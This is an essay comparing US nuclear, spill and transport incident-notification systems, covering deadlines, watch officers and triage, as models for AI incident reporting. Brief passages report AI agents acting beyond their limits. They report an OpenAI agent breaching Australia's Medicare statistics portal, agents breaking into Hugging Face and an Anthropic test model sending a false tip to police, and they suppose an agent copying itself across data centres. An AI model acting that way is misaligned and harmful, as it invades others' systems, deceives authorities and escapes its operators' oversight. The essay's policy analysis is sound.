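# Round-the-clock operations centres for urgent hazard notices as models for AI incident reporting

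## What an operations centre for urgent notices does

An operations centre for urgent notices is a desk staffed around the clock to take first reports of accidents, sort them by urgency and pass them to people who can act on them. An urgent notice is a short first report of an accident, usually made by telephone, before anyone is sure of the causes. Several hazardous industries in the United States are legally required to send these notices, some within hours and some immediately.

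Three American centres serve as models here. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the country's nuclear plants, has an Operations Center in Rockville, Maryland, whose staff receive and evaluate reports of events involving reactors and nuclear materials. The National Response Center, at Coast Guard headquarters, takes first reports of oil spills and chemical releases and forwards them to other agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents. A watch officer is on duty day and night at its Response Operations Center in Washington, according to NTSB's *Report a Transportation Accident*, and aircraft operators must notify the agency of an accident immediately.

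Urgent notices now matter for AI because AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, have acted outside their operators' limits and reached other organisations' systems. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, but waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). Governments have begun to ask for prompt notice. The leaders of a White House task force have warned AI companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

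### From the leak to the responder

Suppose a pump seal fails at 01:00 in a chemical plant on an inland river. (The plant, the leak and the times are fictional; the offices are real.) Solvent runs through a storm drain into the river. A town draws its drinking water from the river thirteen kilometres downstream. The current moves at two kilometres an hour, so the solvent will reach the town's intake at 07:30.

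At 05:30 a worker on rounds smells solvent and finds a pool of it. The shift supervisor must judge whether the leak passes the reporting threshold, which determines the events a company has to report. According to *National Response Center*, a training page from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the federal threshold for oil is any spill that leaves a visible sheen, while the threshold for hazardous substances varies by substance. If the threshold for this solvent is 1,000 pounds and the tank gauge shows about 1,500 pounds missing, the plant has to report the leak. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a company to give notice of such a release immediately.

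The supervisor calls the National Response Center at 05:50 and reaches a watch officer, the person on shift who takes the notice and decides whom to alert. The officer asks who is calling, where the plant is, what escaped and how much, whether it is still escaping and what the plant has done about it. Calls about reactors are similar. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission first take the caller's contact details, then ask which requirement the caller is reporting under, what happened, what the plant has done and what state the reactor is in. They also give the event a number.

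The next step is triage, which means sorting notices by urgency and by who needs to act. This notice is urgent because the solvent is still entering a river. It should go to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) because the plant is inland. The EPA leads the federal response to inland spills and the Coast Guard leads in the coastal zone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil and Chemical Spills*. At 06:05 the watch officer relays the notice to the EPA's regional office and the state's emergency response commission. If the leak had looked like a potential major disaster, the center would also have had to advise FEMA at once.

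The chain ends with a responder, a body with the people, tools and legal power to limit the harm. In this case, the EPA's coordinator calls the waterworks and sends a crew to block the drain. The waterworks shuts its intake at 06:45, 45 minutes before the solvent arrives.

If any one of these steps fails, the solvent gets into the town's water. If the worker skips the pump house, nobody knows about the leak. If the supervisor reads the gauge as 900 pounds missing, the plant has no duty to call. If the office that takes the call doesn't open until nine, the warning comes too late. Even after a prompt call, it comes too late if the watch officer writes down the wrong river or sends the notice to a Coast Guard port. A correct notice is still useless if the coordinator who receives it has no crew and no number for the waterworks.

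A chain of this kind is also less reliable than its individual steps, which here are detection, judgement, call, triage, relay and action. If each of the six works 95% of the time and failures are independent, the whole chain works about 74% of the time (0.95⁶).

Rule-makers can make some steps more forgiving of mistakes, including the judgement about whether an event meets the reporting threshold. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text from 2013, describes how this works. When staff on shift are unsure whether an event meets the criteria, they generally report it. If the company later finds that the event was not reportable, it calls the Operations Center again to retract the notice and explain why. The Commission sets no time limit for retractions. An unnecessary report therefore means a second call for the plant, which is much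 less serious than a missed emergency.

Delays also add up along the chain, though the watch desk accounted for little of the total here. The intake was closed 5 hours and 45 minutes after the seal failed. Detection took four and a half hours, the plant's judgement and call 20 minutes, the watch officer 15 minutes and the responder 40. A faster watch officer could have saved a few minutes, whereas a solvent alarm in the pump house could have saved hours. An operations centre shortens the middle of the chain, but not the time it takes someone to notice the accident.

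### What an urgent notice is not

The urgent notice is separate from the written report, the fuller account that a company files days or weeks later. US nuclear plants must give the Commission both. They telephone first because the Commission may have to act at once, or may need accurate information to answer public concern. *Licensee event report system*, the federal rule published online in the eCFR, requires the written report within 60 days after discovery of the event. The report covers root causes and corrective actions, and engineers use it to spot trends and the precursors of worse accidents. Some abnormalities require only a written report.

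A company that confuses the two, and thinks it must explain an event before reporting it, will report late. After the Australian breach, OpenAI conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, worries about the opposite mistake. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that deadlines that assume a finished root-cause analysis will produce premature and unreliable reports. The Forum speaks for companies that would have to report, but this is a sound argument against demanding causes within hours, though not against requiring a call that gives only the time, the place and what the caller can see.

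An investigation sets out to establish why an accident happened, and it can take far longer than any reporting deadline. The NTSB does not announce a cause while its staff are at the scene, and determining one may take one to two years, according to its *Media Resources*. In aviation the urgent notice starts this work, but a notice need not lead to an investigation. The National Response Center publishes its call records by year, with a warning that they contain initial data that no response agency has validated or investigated. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, points to a similar gap for AI: OpenAI notified European authorities after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, but the European reporting regime does not require an independent external investigation.

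Receiving a notice is separate from responding to it. Despite its name, the National Response Center describes itself as "not a response agency" and as a call center for initial reports. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's center does more. Its staff independently assess whether the reactor is safe and likely to remain so, and in an emergency they monitor the plant's actions, support it with technical analysis and keep other federal agencies informed. Even then, the plant's own crew has the first duty to stabilise the reactor, and the vast majority of notices never require the Commission to activate its incident response programme. The Frontier Model Forum similarly cautions that a mechanism for receiving reports about AI does not itself provide the capacity to act on them. A government could quickly set up and fully staff an AI desk, yet still have nobody for the watch officer to call.

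Of these, confidential schemes for collecting lessons are the easiest to mistake for an operations centre, because they also take in reports of things going wrong. But they exist to learn from many events over years, including near-misses. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a near-miss involving an AI agent as an event that did not become an incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Such reports are useful only if they are frank, and frankness carries legal risk. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) observes that a candid account of what failed, and of when the engineers knew, is as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to a safety researcher.

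A learning scheme therefore has to protect those who contribute. The Forum's member companies signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and they may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum adds that companies would sensibly share less if taking part in such an exchange could trigger a duty to report. An operations centre cannot offer the same protection, because its watch officer has to tell the responder immediately which plant is leaking. One organisation could run both services, but it would need to keep them separate, and callers would have to know which one they had reached.

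### When the clock starts

A reporting deadline is the longest time a rule allows between a starting point and the notice. A deadline of "within one hour" is incomplete unless the rule specifies whether the hour starts when the event happens (occurrence), when someone at the company finds out (discovery), or when the company formally announces an emergency (declaration).

If the chemical plant had one hour to report the leak, instead of its real duty to call immediately, the deadline would depend on when the hour started. The seal failed at 01:00, and the worker found the pool at 05:30. Counted from occurrence, the hour would end at 02:00, three and a half hours before anyone knew of the leak. Counted from discovery, it would end at 06:30. A supervisor who called then would still save the town, but with only five minutes to spare, because the watch officer and the responder need 55 minutes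 between them and the intake would close at 07:25. If the plant manager arrived and declared a site emergency at 07:00, an hour counted from declaration would let the plant lawfully wait until 08:00, half an hour after the solvent had reached the intake.

A deadline that runs from when an event occurs gives companies a strong reason to watch their equipment, because they can miss it without knowing about the event. But it can also put a company in breach before it could have known, and a company that is already hours late through no fault of its own has less to gain from reporting. The Commission therefore uses two starting points. Its manual requires non-emergency calls within one, four or eight hours of occurrence, or of discovery if the event is no longer going on. A newer rule, the eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants*, also limits the duty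 to listed non-emergency events that occurred within three years of the date of discovery.

Starting the clock at discovery suits events that can stay hidden. Under a rule that FindLaw reproduces, a nuclear plant has one hour to report after discovering a cyber attack that harmed its safety or security functions, however long ago the intruder got in. But if a company does not look for such events, it does not discover them and its clock never starts. People can also disagree about whose knowledge counts as discovery. In the chemical plant, the worker smelled solvent some minutes before the supervisor had read the gauge. In a large company, the gap between the first engineer's suspicion and a manager's conclusion could be weeks.

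An AI case shows how much the measured delay can depend on whether it is counted from occurrence or discovery. In July 2026 a model under test at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October. That was at most a couple of weeks after discovery but more than two months after the tip was sent. The police criticised the long delay in both detecting and reporting the tip. Even a one-hour deadline running from discovery would not have shortened most of that delay, which came before Anthropic detected the tip.

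Timing a notice from the declaration of an emergency is precise, because the declaration leaves a recorded time that nobody can dispute later. Nuclear plants must notify the Commission immediately after they have notified state or local agencies, and no later than one hour after declaring an emergency. But the company that must give the notice also decides when to declare, so it controls when the hour starts. In its manual, the Commission therefore tells plants not to delay a declaration when conditions warrant one, since delay can defeat the response. Under the same manual, if staff discover that conditions met the criteria but have since passed without a declaration, the plant need not declare an emergency retrospectively, but it should notify the Operations Center within one hour of the discovery.

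## Graded deadlines: how nuclear plants report within one, four or eight hours

A nuclear plant must telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within one, four or eight hours of a reportable event, with shorter deadlines for events that could do more harm. The rule is section 50.72 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.72). Its text as of July 2026, in the eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, separates declared emergencies from eleven kinds of less serious event.

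The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained the principle when it wrote similar rules for stores of spent fuel. A commenter objected that a store would have four hours to report events that a reactor had to report within one. The Commission replied in *Notification of Events* (1994) that it had based the reporting time on the potential consequences, and that some events could do more harm at a reactor than at a store.

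### Declared emergencies

Each plant has an emergency plan listing conditions that the crew can measure or observe, such as a radiation reading or a loss of electrical power. The plan sorts them into four classes, from the least to the most serious:

- Notification of unusual event: the plant's safety may have declined, but nobody expects a release that would need action off the site.
- Alert: safety has declined substantially or may do so, or hostile action threatens staff or equipment.
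- Site area emergency: systems that protect the public have failed or are likely to, though dangerous exposures should not extend beyond the site boundary.
- General emergency: the reactor core is melting or about to, the containment building may not hold, and dangerous exposures could reach people outside.

After declaring any of these, the plant calls state and local authorities before it calls the Commission. Those authorities sound sirens and order evacuations, while the Commission checks whether the plant has given them good advice. Appendix E, in the same part of the regulations, gives the plant 15 minutes from the declaration to call the authorities. The plant must then call the Commission immediately, and no later than one hour after the declaration.

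Appendix E also requires the crew to be able to assess the situation and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the instruments showing that a listed condition exists. If the plant uses all the time allowed at each step, it notifies the state 30 minutes after the instruments first showed the problem and the Commission after 75 minutes.

### Eleven lesser events

The table lists all eleven non-emergency events. Its last column marks the six that Furstenau (2024), in *Proposed Rule*, recommended on behalf of the Commission's staff that the agency drop. Technical specifications are the operating limits attached to a plant's licence.

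| Deadline | Event | Written report within 60 days? | 2024 staff plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | The plant departs from its technical specifications because public safety demands it at once | Yes | Keep |
| 4 hours | Operators start a shutdown that the technical specifications require | Only if they complete it | Keep |
| 4 hours | The reactor protection system, which stops the nuclear reaction quickly, operates while the reactor is running | Yes | Keep |
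| 4 hours | Emergency cooling water enters the reactor's coolant system, or should have, on a genuine signal | Yes | Drop |
| 4 hours | The plant plans a news release, or notifies another agency, about a matter of health, safety or the environment | No | Drop |
| 8 hours | The plant or its main safety barriers seriously degrade | Yes | Keep |
| 8 hours | The plant is in a condition that nobody has analysed and that significantly reduces safety | Yes | Keep |
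| 8 hours | A listed safety system, such as the emergency diesel generators, starts on a genuine signal | Yes | Drop |
| 8 hours | A fault could have stopped the plant from shutting down, removing heat, containing radioactivity or limiting an accident | Yes | Drop |
| 8 hours | A radioactively contaminated person goes to an outside hospital for treatment | No | Drop |
| 8 hours | The plant loses much of its ability to assess an emergency, communicate or support a response off the site | No | Drop |

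The one-hour category covers only one event, the rare case in which operators break a licence condition to protect the public. They may do this if the public needs protection immediately and no permitted action would clearly protect it as well. According to the Commission's 2013 training manual, plants have used this exception to suspend parts of their security plans during hurricanes and to send fire brigade members to an off-site fire. The deadline is presumably short because the plant is then running outside limits that the Commission approved.

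Several of the other entries depend on whether a signal was genuine. A plant must report a diesel generator starting because its electrical supply has lost voltage, but does not have to telephone if a broken relay starts the same diesel. The exception is the protection system of a running reactor. The plant must report any activation of that system within four hours, even if a faulty instrument caused it, unless the activation was part of a planned sequence.

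Reporting also depends more on whether the plant could still have performed its safety functions than on whether individual parts failed. If both halves of a two-part emergency spray system fail, the plant must call even if the spray wasn't needed, but it doesn't have to call if one half still works. The manual applies the same test to warning sirens, so a plant must report the loss of a large number of sirens but not a brief outage of one.

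Plants also call the Commission about news releases, because journalists, officials and worried residents will ring it too and its staff need to have answers ready. The manual therefore advises plants to call before they issue the release. It says the Commission does not need calls about minor matters such as peaceful demonstrations or a failed aircraft warning light on the plant's chimney.

The third column reflects the purpose of the written report, which section 50.73 requires so that engineers can learn from events. A news release or a trip to hospital gives them little to study once public interest has passed, so the plant does not have to write a report unless the event also meets another criterion. Other events need a written report but no call. For example, a plant may discover that a component had been out of service for longer than its technical specifications permit. Engineers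 can learn from that, but the Commission does not need to act on it urgently.

### The call

The shift manager is usually responsible for the call. The Emergency Notification System connects the plant directly to the Headquarters Operations Officer, the Commission's watch officer, through special telephones in the control room, the technical support centre and the emergency operations facility. If the system fails, the plant can use an ordinary, mobile or satellite telephone, or a radio link to another site that can pass the message on.

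The officer wants to know how much the event matters for safety, what condition the plant is in now and what could happen next. An optional worksheet lists the questions in their usual order, so that the caller can prepare answers. According to the manual, callers should use the proper names of systems and avoid local jargon, because the officer may never have seen the plant and has to explain the event to managers who haven't either. The Commission records the conversation and keeps the recording for a month in case of an inquiry.

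According to the Commission's slides on reporting to the Operations Center, in an emergency the officer also asks which condition in the emergency plan the plant has met, what could make the emergency worse and what would bring it down a level. The officer may ask the caller to stay on the line and talk to the agency's managers. Under section 50.72, a plant must keep a line open continuously if the Commission requests it.

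The plant must keep reporting while the event lasts. It must call again immediately if conditions get worse or if the emergency changes class or ends. It must also pass on the results of new assessments, say whether protective measures are working and report any plant behaviour the crew does not understand. This last duty is valuable because people under pressure tend to hold back a strange reading until they can explain it.

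A plant that declares an alert or a more serious emergency must also switch on an automatic data link within an hour of declaring it. The link sends readings from the core and cooling system, conditions inside the containment building, the rate of any radioactive release and the weather at the site. These data show whether the core is in danger and where the wind would carry a release. Because the link is automatic, the crew don't have to read out numbers by telephone while they are trying to stabilise the reactor.

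After the call, the officer alerts the Commission's inspector and project manager for the site. Other staff consider whether the event needs a special inspection. The Operations Center enters the notice in a database, e-mails it to staff and posts it on the public website by the next working day, unless it concerns security. Inspectors follow up at their next suitable visit and close the event in an inspection report.

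Most notices go no further than this, and some turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose a high-pressure emergency pump fails a test on a Friday night. The pump has no backup in its own system, so its failure could mean the loss of a safety function, which the plant must report within eight hours. The shift manager can't determine overnight whether the function was lost, so the plant reports the failure by telephone. On Tuesday, engineers find that a gauge was wrong and the pump would have worked. The plant calls again, cites the event number and explains why it is withdrawing the notice.

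The Commission keeps the original notice on its website and adds the retraction, so the public can see both what the plant first reported and what it later found. Anyone can count the retractions to judge how often plants report too much. A false alarm brings a plant a little bad publicity, but a company that hid an event could not later pass off its silence as a retraction.

### An alert in Virginia

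A notice from the North Anna nuclear plant in Virginia went through most of these steps in 2011. At 13:51 on 23 August, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake struck near the plant. Both reactors shut down automatically, the site lost power from the grid and four emergency diesel generators started. At 14:03, twelve minutes after the earthquake, the plant declared an alert.

It then had until 14:18 to reach state and local authorities, and until 15:03 to call the Commission and switch on the data link. The shutdowns and the diesel starts were separately reportable, with limits of four and eight hours. But those limits apply only to events a plant has not already reported as part of an emergency, so one notice covered the emergency, the shutdowns and the diesel starts.

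One of the diesels soon failed with a coolant leak, leaving the site with less backup power while the grid was still down. A plant has to report that kind of worsening at once. The next day the plant lowered the emergency level to an unusual event and then ended the emergency, and it had to send another notice for each change.

The Commission sent a special inspection team. The plant's written report was due by 22 October, 60 days after the earthquake. Because the shaking had exceeded what the plant's designers had allowed for, the company also had to show that the reactors were fit to run again. The Commission agreed to a restart on 11 November, eleven weeks after an emergency that had lasted about a day.

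### What Three Mile Island changed

The Commission had no direct line to the plants in March 1979. At about 04:00 on 28 March, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. One of the plant's two reactors lost cooling water, and about half of its core melted. The plant declared a site emergency shortly before 07:00.

John Kemeny's inquiry for President Carter traced the calls made after Three Mile Island declared an emergency. Plant staff reached the state's emergency agency within minutes. When they called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regional office near Philadelphia, they got an answering service because the office had not opened, and the duty officer was on the way to work. Regional staff learned of the accident at about 07:45. By about 08:00 headquarters also knew, and staff were activating the agency's operations centre.

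A desk staffed overnight would have saved roughly 40 minutes, but it could not have shortened the nearly three hours before the declaration, when the operators did not understand that the core was losing water.

The bad information that came after the first call mattered at least as much as the late start. Two days into the accident, the Commission's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, compared himself and the state's governor to "a couple of blind men". Some of the missing facts had been available in the control room on the first day. Staff there had dismissed very high core temperature readings as instrument faults, and a sharp rise in pressure inside the containment building, caused by burning hydrogen, went largely unexplained. A second inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin for the Commission itself, found no proof that the company had deliberately withheld such information. The company's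 staff had not passed the readings on because they did not understand what they meant.

The Commission introduced much of the present system in response to these failures. In April 1979 it told plants to call within an hour whenever a reactor was not in a controlled or expected condition, and then to keep the line open. It installed direct telephone lines and began to staff the Operations Center around the clock. In 1980 the Commission and the Federal Emergency Management Agency introduced the four emergency classes. The rule for the data link followed in 1991.

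The first version of section 50.72, issued in 1980, gave plants one hour to report any event on its list. The Commission relaxed the rule in 1983, when it split the list between one hour and four hours, and again in October 2000, when it added the eight-hour category. Under the rule in the 1994 notice, a plant had four hours to report the loss of a safety function or the transport of a contaminated person to hospital, and now it has eight. The deadline for the written report has also increased, from 30 days to 60.

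In an advance notice of the change, *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors*, the Commission said it wanted to cut the burden of reporting events with little or no safety significance and to bring the rules closer to actual risk. The longer limits are tolerable because a shorter one applies if an event gets worse. A plant has eight hours to report a damaged safety barrier only while it stays below the conditions for an emergency. Once it reaches them, the crew has to declare an emergency, and the one-hour limit applies.

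### Cyber attacks

Section 73.77 of the same regulations sets deadlines for reporting cyber attacks on nuclear plants, based on how close an attack came to doing harm. A plant has one hour to report an attack that damaged safety, security or emergency functions. According to the text on FindLaw, it has four hours to report an attack that could have damaged them, or any suspected attack by someone with authorised access to the systems. It has eight hours to report signs that someone may be gathering intelligence or planning an attack.

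When a plant finds an ordinary weakness in its cyber defences, it records the weakness in its own fault-tracking system within 24 hours instead of reporting it to the Operations Center. The watch officer does not have to deal with routine software flaws, but the company still keeps track of them and inspectors can find them later.

A plant must also file a written report within 60 days of calling about an attack that caused harm, could have caused harm or came from inside. It need not file one after reporting suspicions that someone is planning an attack. If the plant retracts a notice before filing the written report, it no longer has to file one, but if it retracts the notice afterwards, it must submit a revised report.

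A cyber notice may contain classified information, so the rule covers what a plant must do if its secure telephone is not working. The plant must still call on time, tell the officer that its secure line is down, and give as much information as it can without revealing anything classified. If the event is serious enough, the Commission's emergency managers may direct the caller to give the classified details over an open line. The plant then records that instruction in its written report. A developer reporting the theft of a secret AI model would face the same conflict between reporting on time and protecting secrets, and a rule-maker could settle it in advance in a similar way.

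### New reactors and a shorter list

Since 29 April 2026, companies have been able to license reactors under Part 53, a new set of rules. The Commission's final rule describes it as an alternative framework for future plants, including designs not cooled by ordinary water. Section 53.1630 keeps the one-, four- and eight-hour limits but cuts the list of non-emergency events from eleven to seven. News releases and contaminated patients are among the events it no longer lists. It adds any unplanned movement, change of state or chemical reaction involving a significant amount of radioactive material, a category that suits unfamiliar designs.

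Part 53 also loosens the requirement to telephone. According to the eCFR, a plant may send a four-hour or eight-hour notice by another method if it arrives in time and the plant confirms that the Commission has received it. Emergencies and one-hour events still go through the Emergency Notification System. The confirmation stops a company from meeting its deadline with a message that nobody has read. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to confirm receipt of the message it sent to a general public inbox about the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal.

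Older plants may get similar relief. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, asked the Commission to abolish all the non-emergency notices. In slides for a meeting with the Commission, it called them outdated and a burden without benefit to public health and safety. The Commission agreed in 2021 to consider changes, but told staff not to make resident inspectors, the Commission employees stationed at each site, take over the plants' work of gathering and checking information. It also told staff to stop if the costs outweighed the benefits or if the agency would lose too much awareness of events.

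The resulting proposal, in June 2024, would have dropped the six events marked in the table and allowed plants to submit some of the remaining notices through a web portal. Furstenau argued that the six were unimportant to safety, did not need prompt action or would reach the Commission by other routes. The drawback, according to the paper, was that headquarters and the public would learn of some events later. The paper's estimate of the net benefit over the life of the rule was $3.7 million to $4.7 million, depending on the discount rate. The higher figure comes to only about $50,000 for each of the country's reactors.

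A staff member formally dissented, arguing that the plan would make the Commission less open and that the agency could not stay aware of events without relying on the resident inspectors, which the Commission had forbidden. The objection is strongest for planned news releases, contaminated patients and the loss of emergency communications, because plants do not have to file written reports on these. If plants no longer had to telephone either, headquarters would depend on an inspector noticing the event and passing it on.

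As a compromise, another staff member suggested keeping the notices about emergency cooling, safety systems and lost safety functions, but giving plants more than eight hours to submit some of them. The same paper recommended keeping the notice about lost communications, or at least asking the states how removing it would affect their ability to protect the public. Part 53 keeps this notice. The case for it is the strongest, because a plant that cannot sound its sirens may need outside help before anything else goes wrong.

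The 2024 proposal never became a separate rule. The Commission's list of decisions, *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2024 Commission Papers*, last reviewed in June 2026, has no entry for it. By then the staff had merged the work into a wider overhaul of reactor regulation, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026). The Commission proposed that overhaul, which includes updated requirements for non-emergency events, in September 2026 (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The public had 30 days to comment, half the period staff had planned for the narrower proposal.

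The timetable was already tight in February, when the staff expected to publish the proposal in May and the final rule on 23 November, and the proposal came about four months late. The cyber deadlines may also change. A separate proposal on plant security covers both cybersecurity and event notifications, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes security regulation changes*.

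## One telephone number for oil and chemical releases

The National Response Center has taken first reports of oil and chemical spills since 1974. Unlike the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Operations Center, it passes them on and leaves both the assessment and the response to others.

A pure relay suits spills because a spill may concern many agencies. A nuclear plant has one federal safety regulator and a special telephone for reaching it, but a leaking railway tank car may concern the EPA, the Coast Guard, the railway regulator, the workplace safety agency and the state, and the person standing next to it is unlikely to know which of them is in charge. The National Response Team, the committee of federal agencies that plans for spills, wrote in its review, the *National Response Center Analysis Report* (2005), that callers need not work out exactly what kind of incident they have or who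 should respond.

### The duty to call

The duty to report comes from two laws. Under the Clean Water Act, the person in charge of a ship or facility must notify the center immediately on learning of an unlawful discharge of oil. The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980, usually called the Superfund law, imposes the same duty for hazardous substances.

The Superfund law also requires the center to pass each notice quickly to all appropriate agencies, including the governor of any affected state. A federal regulation, 40 CFR 300.125, sets out the procedure. The text reproduced by J. J. Keller (2025), a compliance publisher, makes the center the single point of contact for reporting pollution. Companies must report by telephone, and the center must immediately telephone the federal official responsible for the area.

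A company that cannot reach the center has no excuse for waiting, because it may call that official directly or, failing that, the nearest Coast Guard unit. EPA's *Who must be notified of a release under CERCLA?* adds that the center must still receive the report, from either the official or the company.

An oil spill is reportable if it leaves a visible sheen on the water or a sludge or emulsion beneath it, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. A deckhand can apply this test without instruments and without knowing how much oil has escaped, though it is less useful in the dark.

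Chemical releases may be invisible, so each listed substance has a reportable quantity. According to EPA's *Emergency Release Notifications*, a company must report a release if at least that amount escapes within any 24-hour period. The period can start at any hour, which matters for slow leaks.

Under the parallel rules on notifying state and local bodies, for example, a release to the air of less than 1,000 pounds of nitrogen dioxide from burning fuel in 24 hours is exempt, according to the Environmental Resource Center, a training company. Suppose a faulty boiler starts to give off 60 pounds an hour at 18:00. At 10:40 the next morning, the total reaches 1,000 pounds and the company has to report, even though the boiler released only 360 pounds on the first calendar day and 640 on the second. If engineers had stopped the release at 10:00, the total would have been 960 pounds and the exemption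 would have applied.

Members of the public, firefighters and other government agencies use the same free number as companies, and callers need not give a name. The center may therefore hear about a spill that the company has missed or does not want to report.

### From the caller to the On-Scene Coordinator

The watch officer records whatever details the caller can give about the spill and who is responsible for it. The center can bring in an interpreter for a spill near the Mexican or Canadian border, or connect the caller directly to another agency. The officer then writes a report with an identification number, which other agencies can use to refer to the same event.

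The center's most important notice goes by telephone to the On-Scene Coordinator, the federal official who directs the response to a spill. The EPA provides coordinators for inland spills, the Coast Guard for coastal spills, and the Departments of Defense and Energy for their own sites. States receive their notices by fax or e-mail. In 2005 the center sent them to every state except Vermont, which had opted out. Indian tribes can also sign up for notices of spills that affect their land, according to EPA's *National Response Center*.

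Other federal agencies set criteria for the notices they want. A railway regulator, for instance, can ask for only those that involve trains. The watch officer can apply each agency's criteria instead of guessing who might be interested.

The coordinator finds out what the company and the state and local responders are already doing, then decides how much federal help they need, if any. The coordinator monitors the clean-up if they can manage it themselves, but otherwise can call on specialist teams and contractors, and may take command at any time.

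The regional or district head of the lead agency has to name this person in advance, as part of planning for spills, according to J. J. Keller's *Response operations* (2025). A watch officer who receives a call at night can therefore look up the location and find the coordinator's name, and agencies don't have to decide who leads during the spill. The coordinator also has time before any accident to learn where the water intakes are and which local contractors own boats. Until the coordinator arrives, the first federal official from a member agency to reach the scene should coordinate the response.

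This arrangement relies on a map to show whose area a spill is in, but an AI agent that has copied itself between data centres may have no single location to look up. Location can cause problems for spills too. Some agencies told the National Response Team that the center had notified the wrong coordinator when a spill was near the boundary between the Coast Guard's zone and the EPA's. The center then began notifying both, which does little harm compared with failing to notify the right one.

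### How many reports the center handles

FEMA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the government's ocean and weather agency, both put the volume at about 30,000 notices a year. NOAA's figure appears in *OR&R Joins RDML Tim Gallaudet and Others for U.S. National Response Center* (2019), an account of a visit by the agency. HSToday gives an exact total of 25,760 for 2019, or about 70 a day.

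According to the 2005 analysis, the center wrote 33,909 reports in the 2004 fiscal year and sent 226,681 notices about them, nearly seven for each report. EPA regional offices received 47% of the notices and local Coast Guard offices 23%. These two agencies supply the coordinators, and most of the other notices went to agencies with a narrower interest.

The analysis also gives a figure of 135,626 calls that year, but this is less trustworthy because somebody probably estimated it by multiplying the number of reports by four. The number of calls was exactly four times the number of reports in each of the previous two years, and only ten short of that in 2004.

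Most notices create little work for any one recipient. NOAA's scientific coordinators receive every report, but On-Scene Coordinators ask them for help about 200 times a year, or for less than 1% of reports. Sending a report to an agency that doesn't need it creates little work, provided that the agency's staff can quickly recognise the reports they do need.

When the National Response Team surveyed the center's users, people from 21 agencies replied. Seventy per cent were satisfied, 20% generally satisfied and 10% not satisfied. Respondents valued having one federal collection point and worried that without it companies would have to call many agencies, which would receive conflicting accounts.

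Their complaints were mostly about ordinary clerical work. Callers had waited a long time on hold, and respondents suspected that the center had too few staff. Some agencies received several notices about the same incident. Reports contained misspellings, and the center's contact details for agencies were out of date. Without satellite coordinates, it was often hard to tell exactly where a spill was. A relay adds no expertise, so its value depends heavily on getting these details right.

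Funding was also a problem. Congress did not fund the center directly, so the center charged the agencies that received its notices. An agency paid $850 a year for up to 499 notices by fax or e-mail, and $107,500 for 25,000 or more. Some agencies never signed an agreement, but the center kept notifying them without being paid. Because those agencies had not set criteria for which reports they wanted, some received reports that were of no use to them.

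By the time of the review, the EPA and the Coast Guard had agreed to pay for the center's core work on spills. The review recommended that Congress fund the center directly, so that agencies could specify what they wanted to hear about without negotiating a price. This is a good recommendation, because an agency that pays for each band of notices has a reason to request fewer to save money, and might then miss something important.

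### Reporting once to several agencies

One call to the National Response Center satisfies the federal reporting duties under the Superfund law and the Clean Water Act, as well as others under the laws on hazardous waste and the transport of hazardous materials. If a release could expose people outside the site, the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act also requires the company to notify the state's emergency response commission and the local emergency planning committee, then follow up in writing. The call to the center doesn't satisfy this duty, even though the center sends its own notice to the state.

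The Chemical Safety Board, a small federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, can use reports that companies have already made to the National Response Center. The Board's rule requires companies to report any accidental release that causes a death, a serious injury or at least $1 million in property damage. According to FindLaw's *Reporting an accidental release*, a company that has called the Center can comply by sending the Board its report number within 30 minutes of making that report. Otherwise, it must report the details listed in the rule directly to the Board within eight hours of the release.

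Congress seems to have wanted an even simpler process. Under the law that created the Board, as quoted in the Board's guidance, a report to the National Response Center satisfies the Board's reporting rules, and the center must promptly tell the Board about releases within the Board's remit. The Board's rule also requires an e-mail with the report's number. This extra step is probably worth the trouble, because the number directs the Board's staff to a report that the company already believes meets their threshold. The NSPE, a society of professional engineers, counts 120 reports to the Board in fiscal 2025, while the center receives tens of thousands a year.

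The company can correct its report without penalty within 30 days, or within a further 60 if it explains the delay. It sends corrections to the Board, quoting the original report number, and must not send them to the National Response Center, so the center's record shows only what was first reported.

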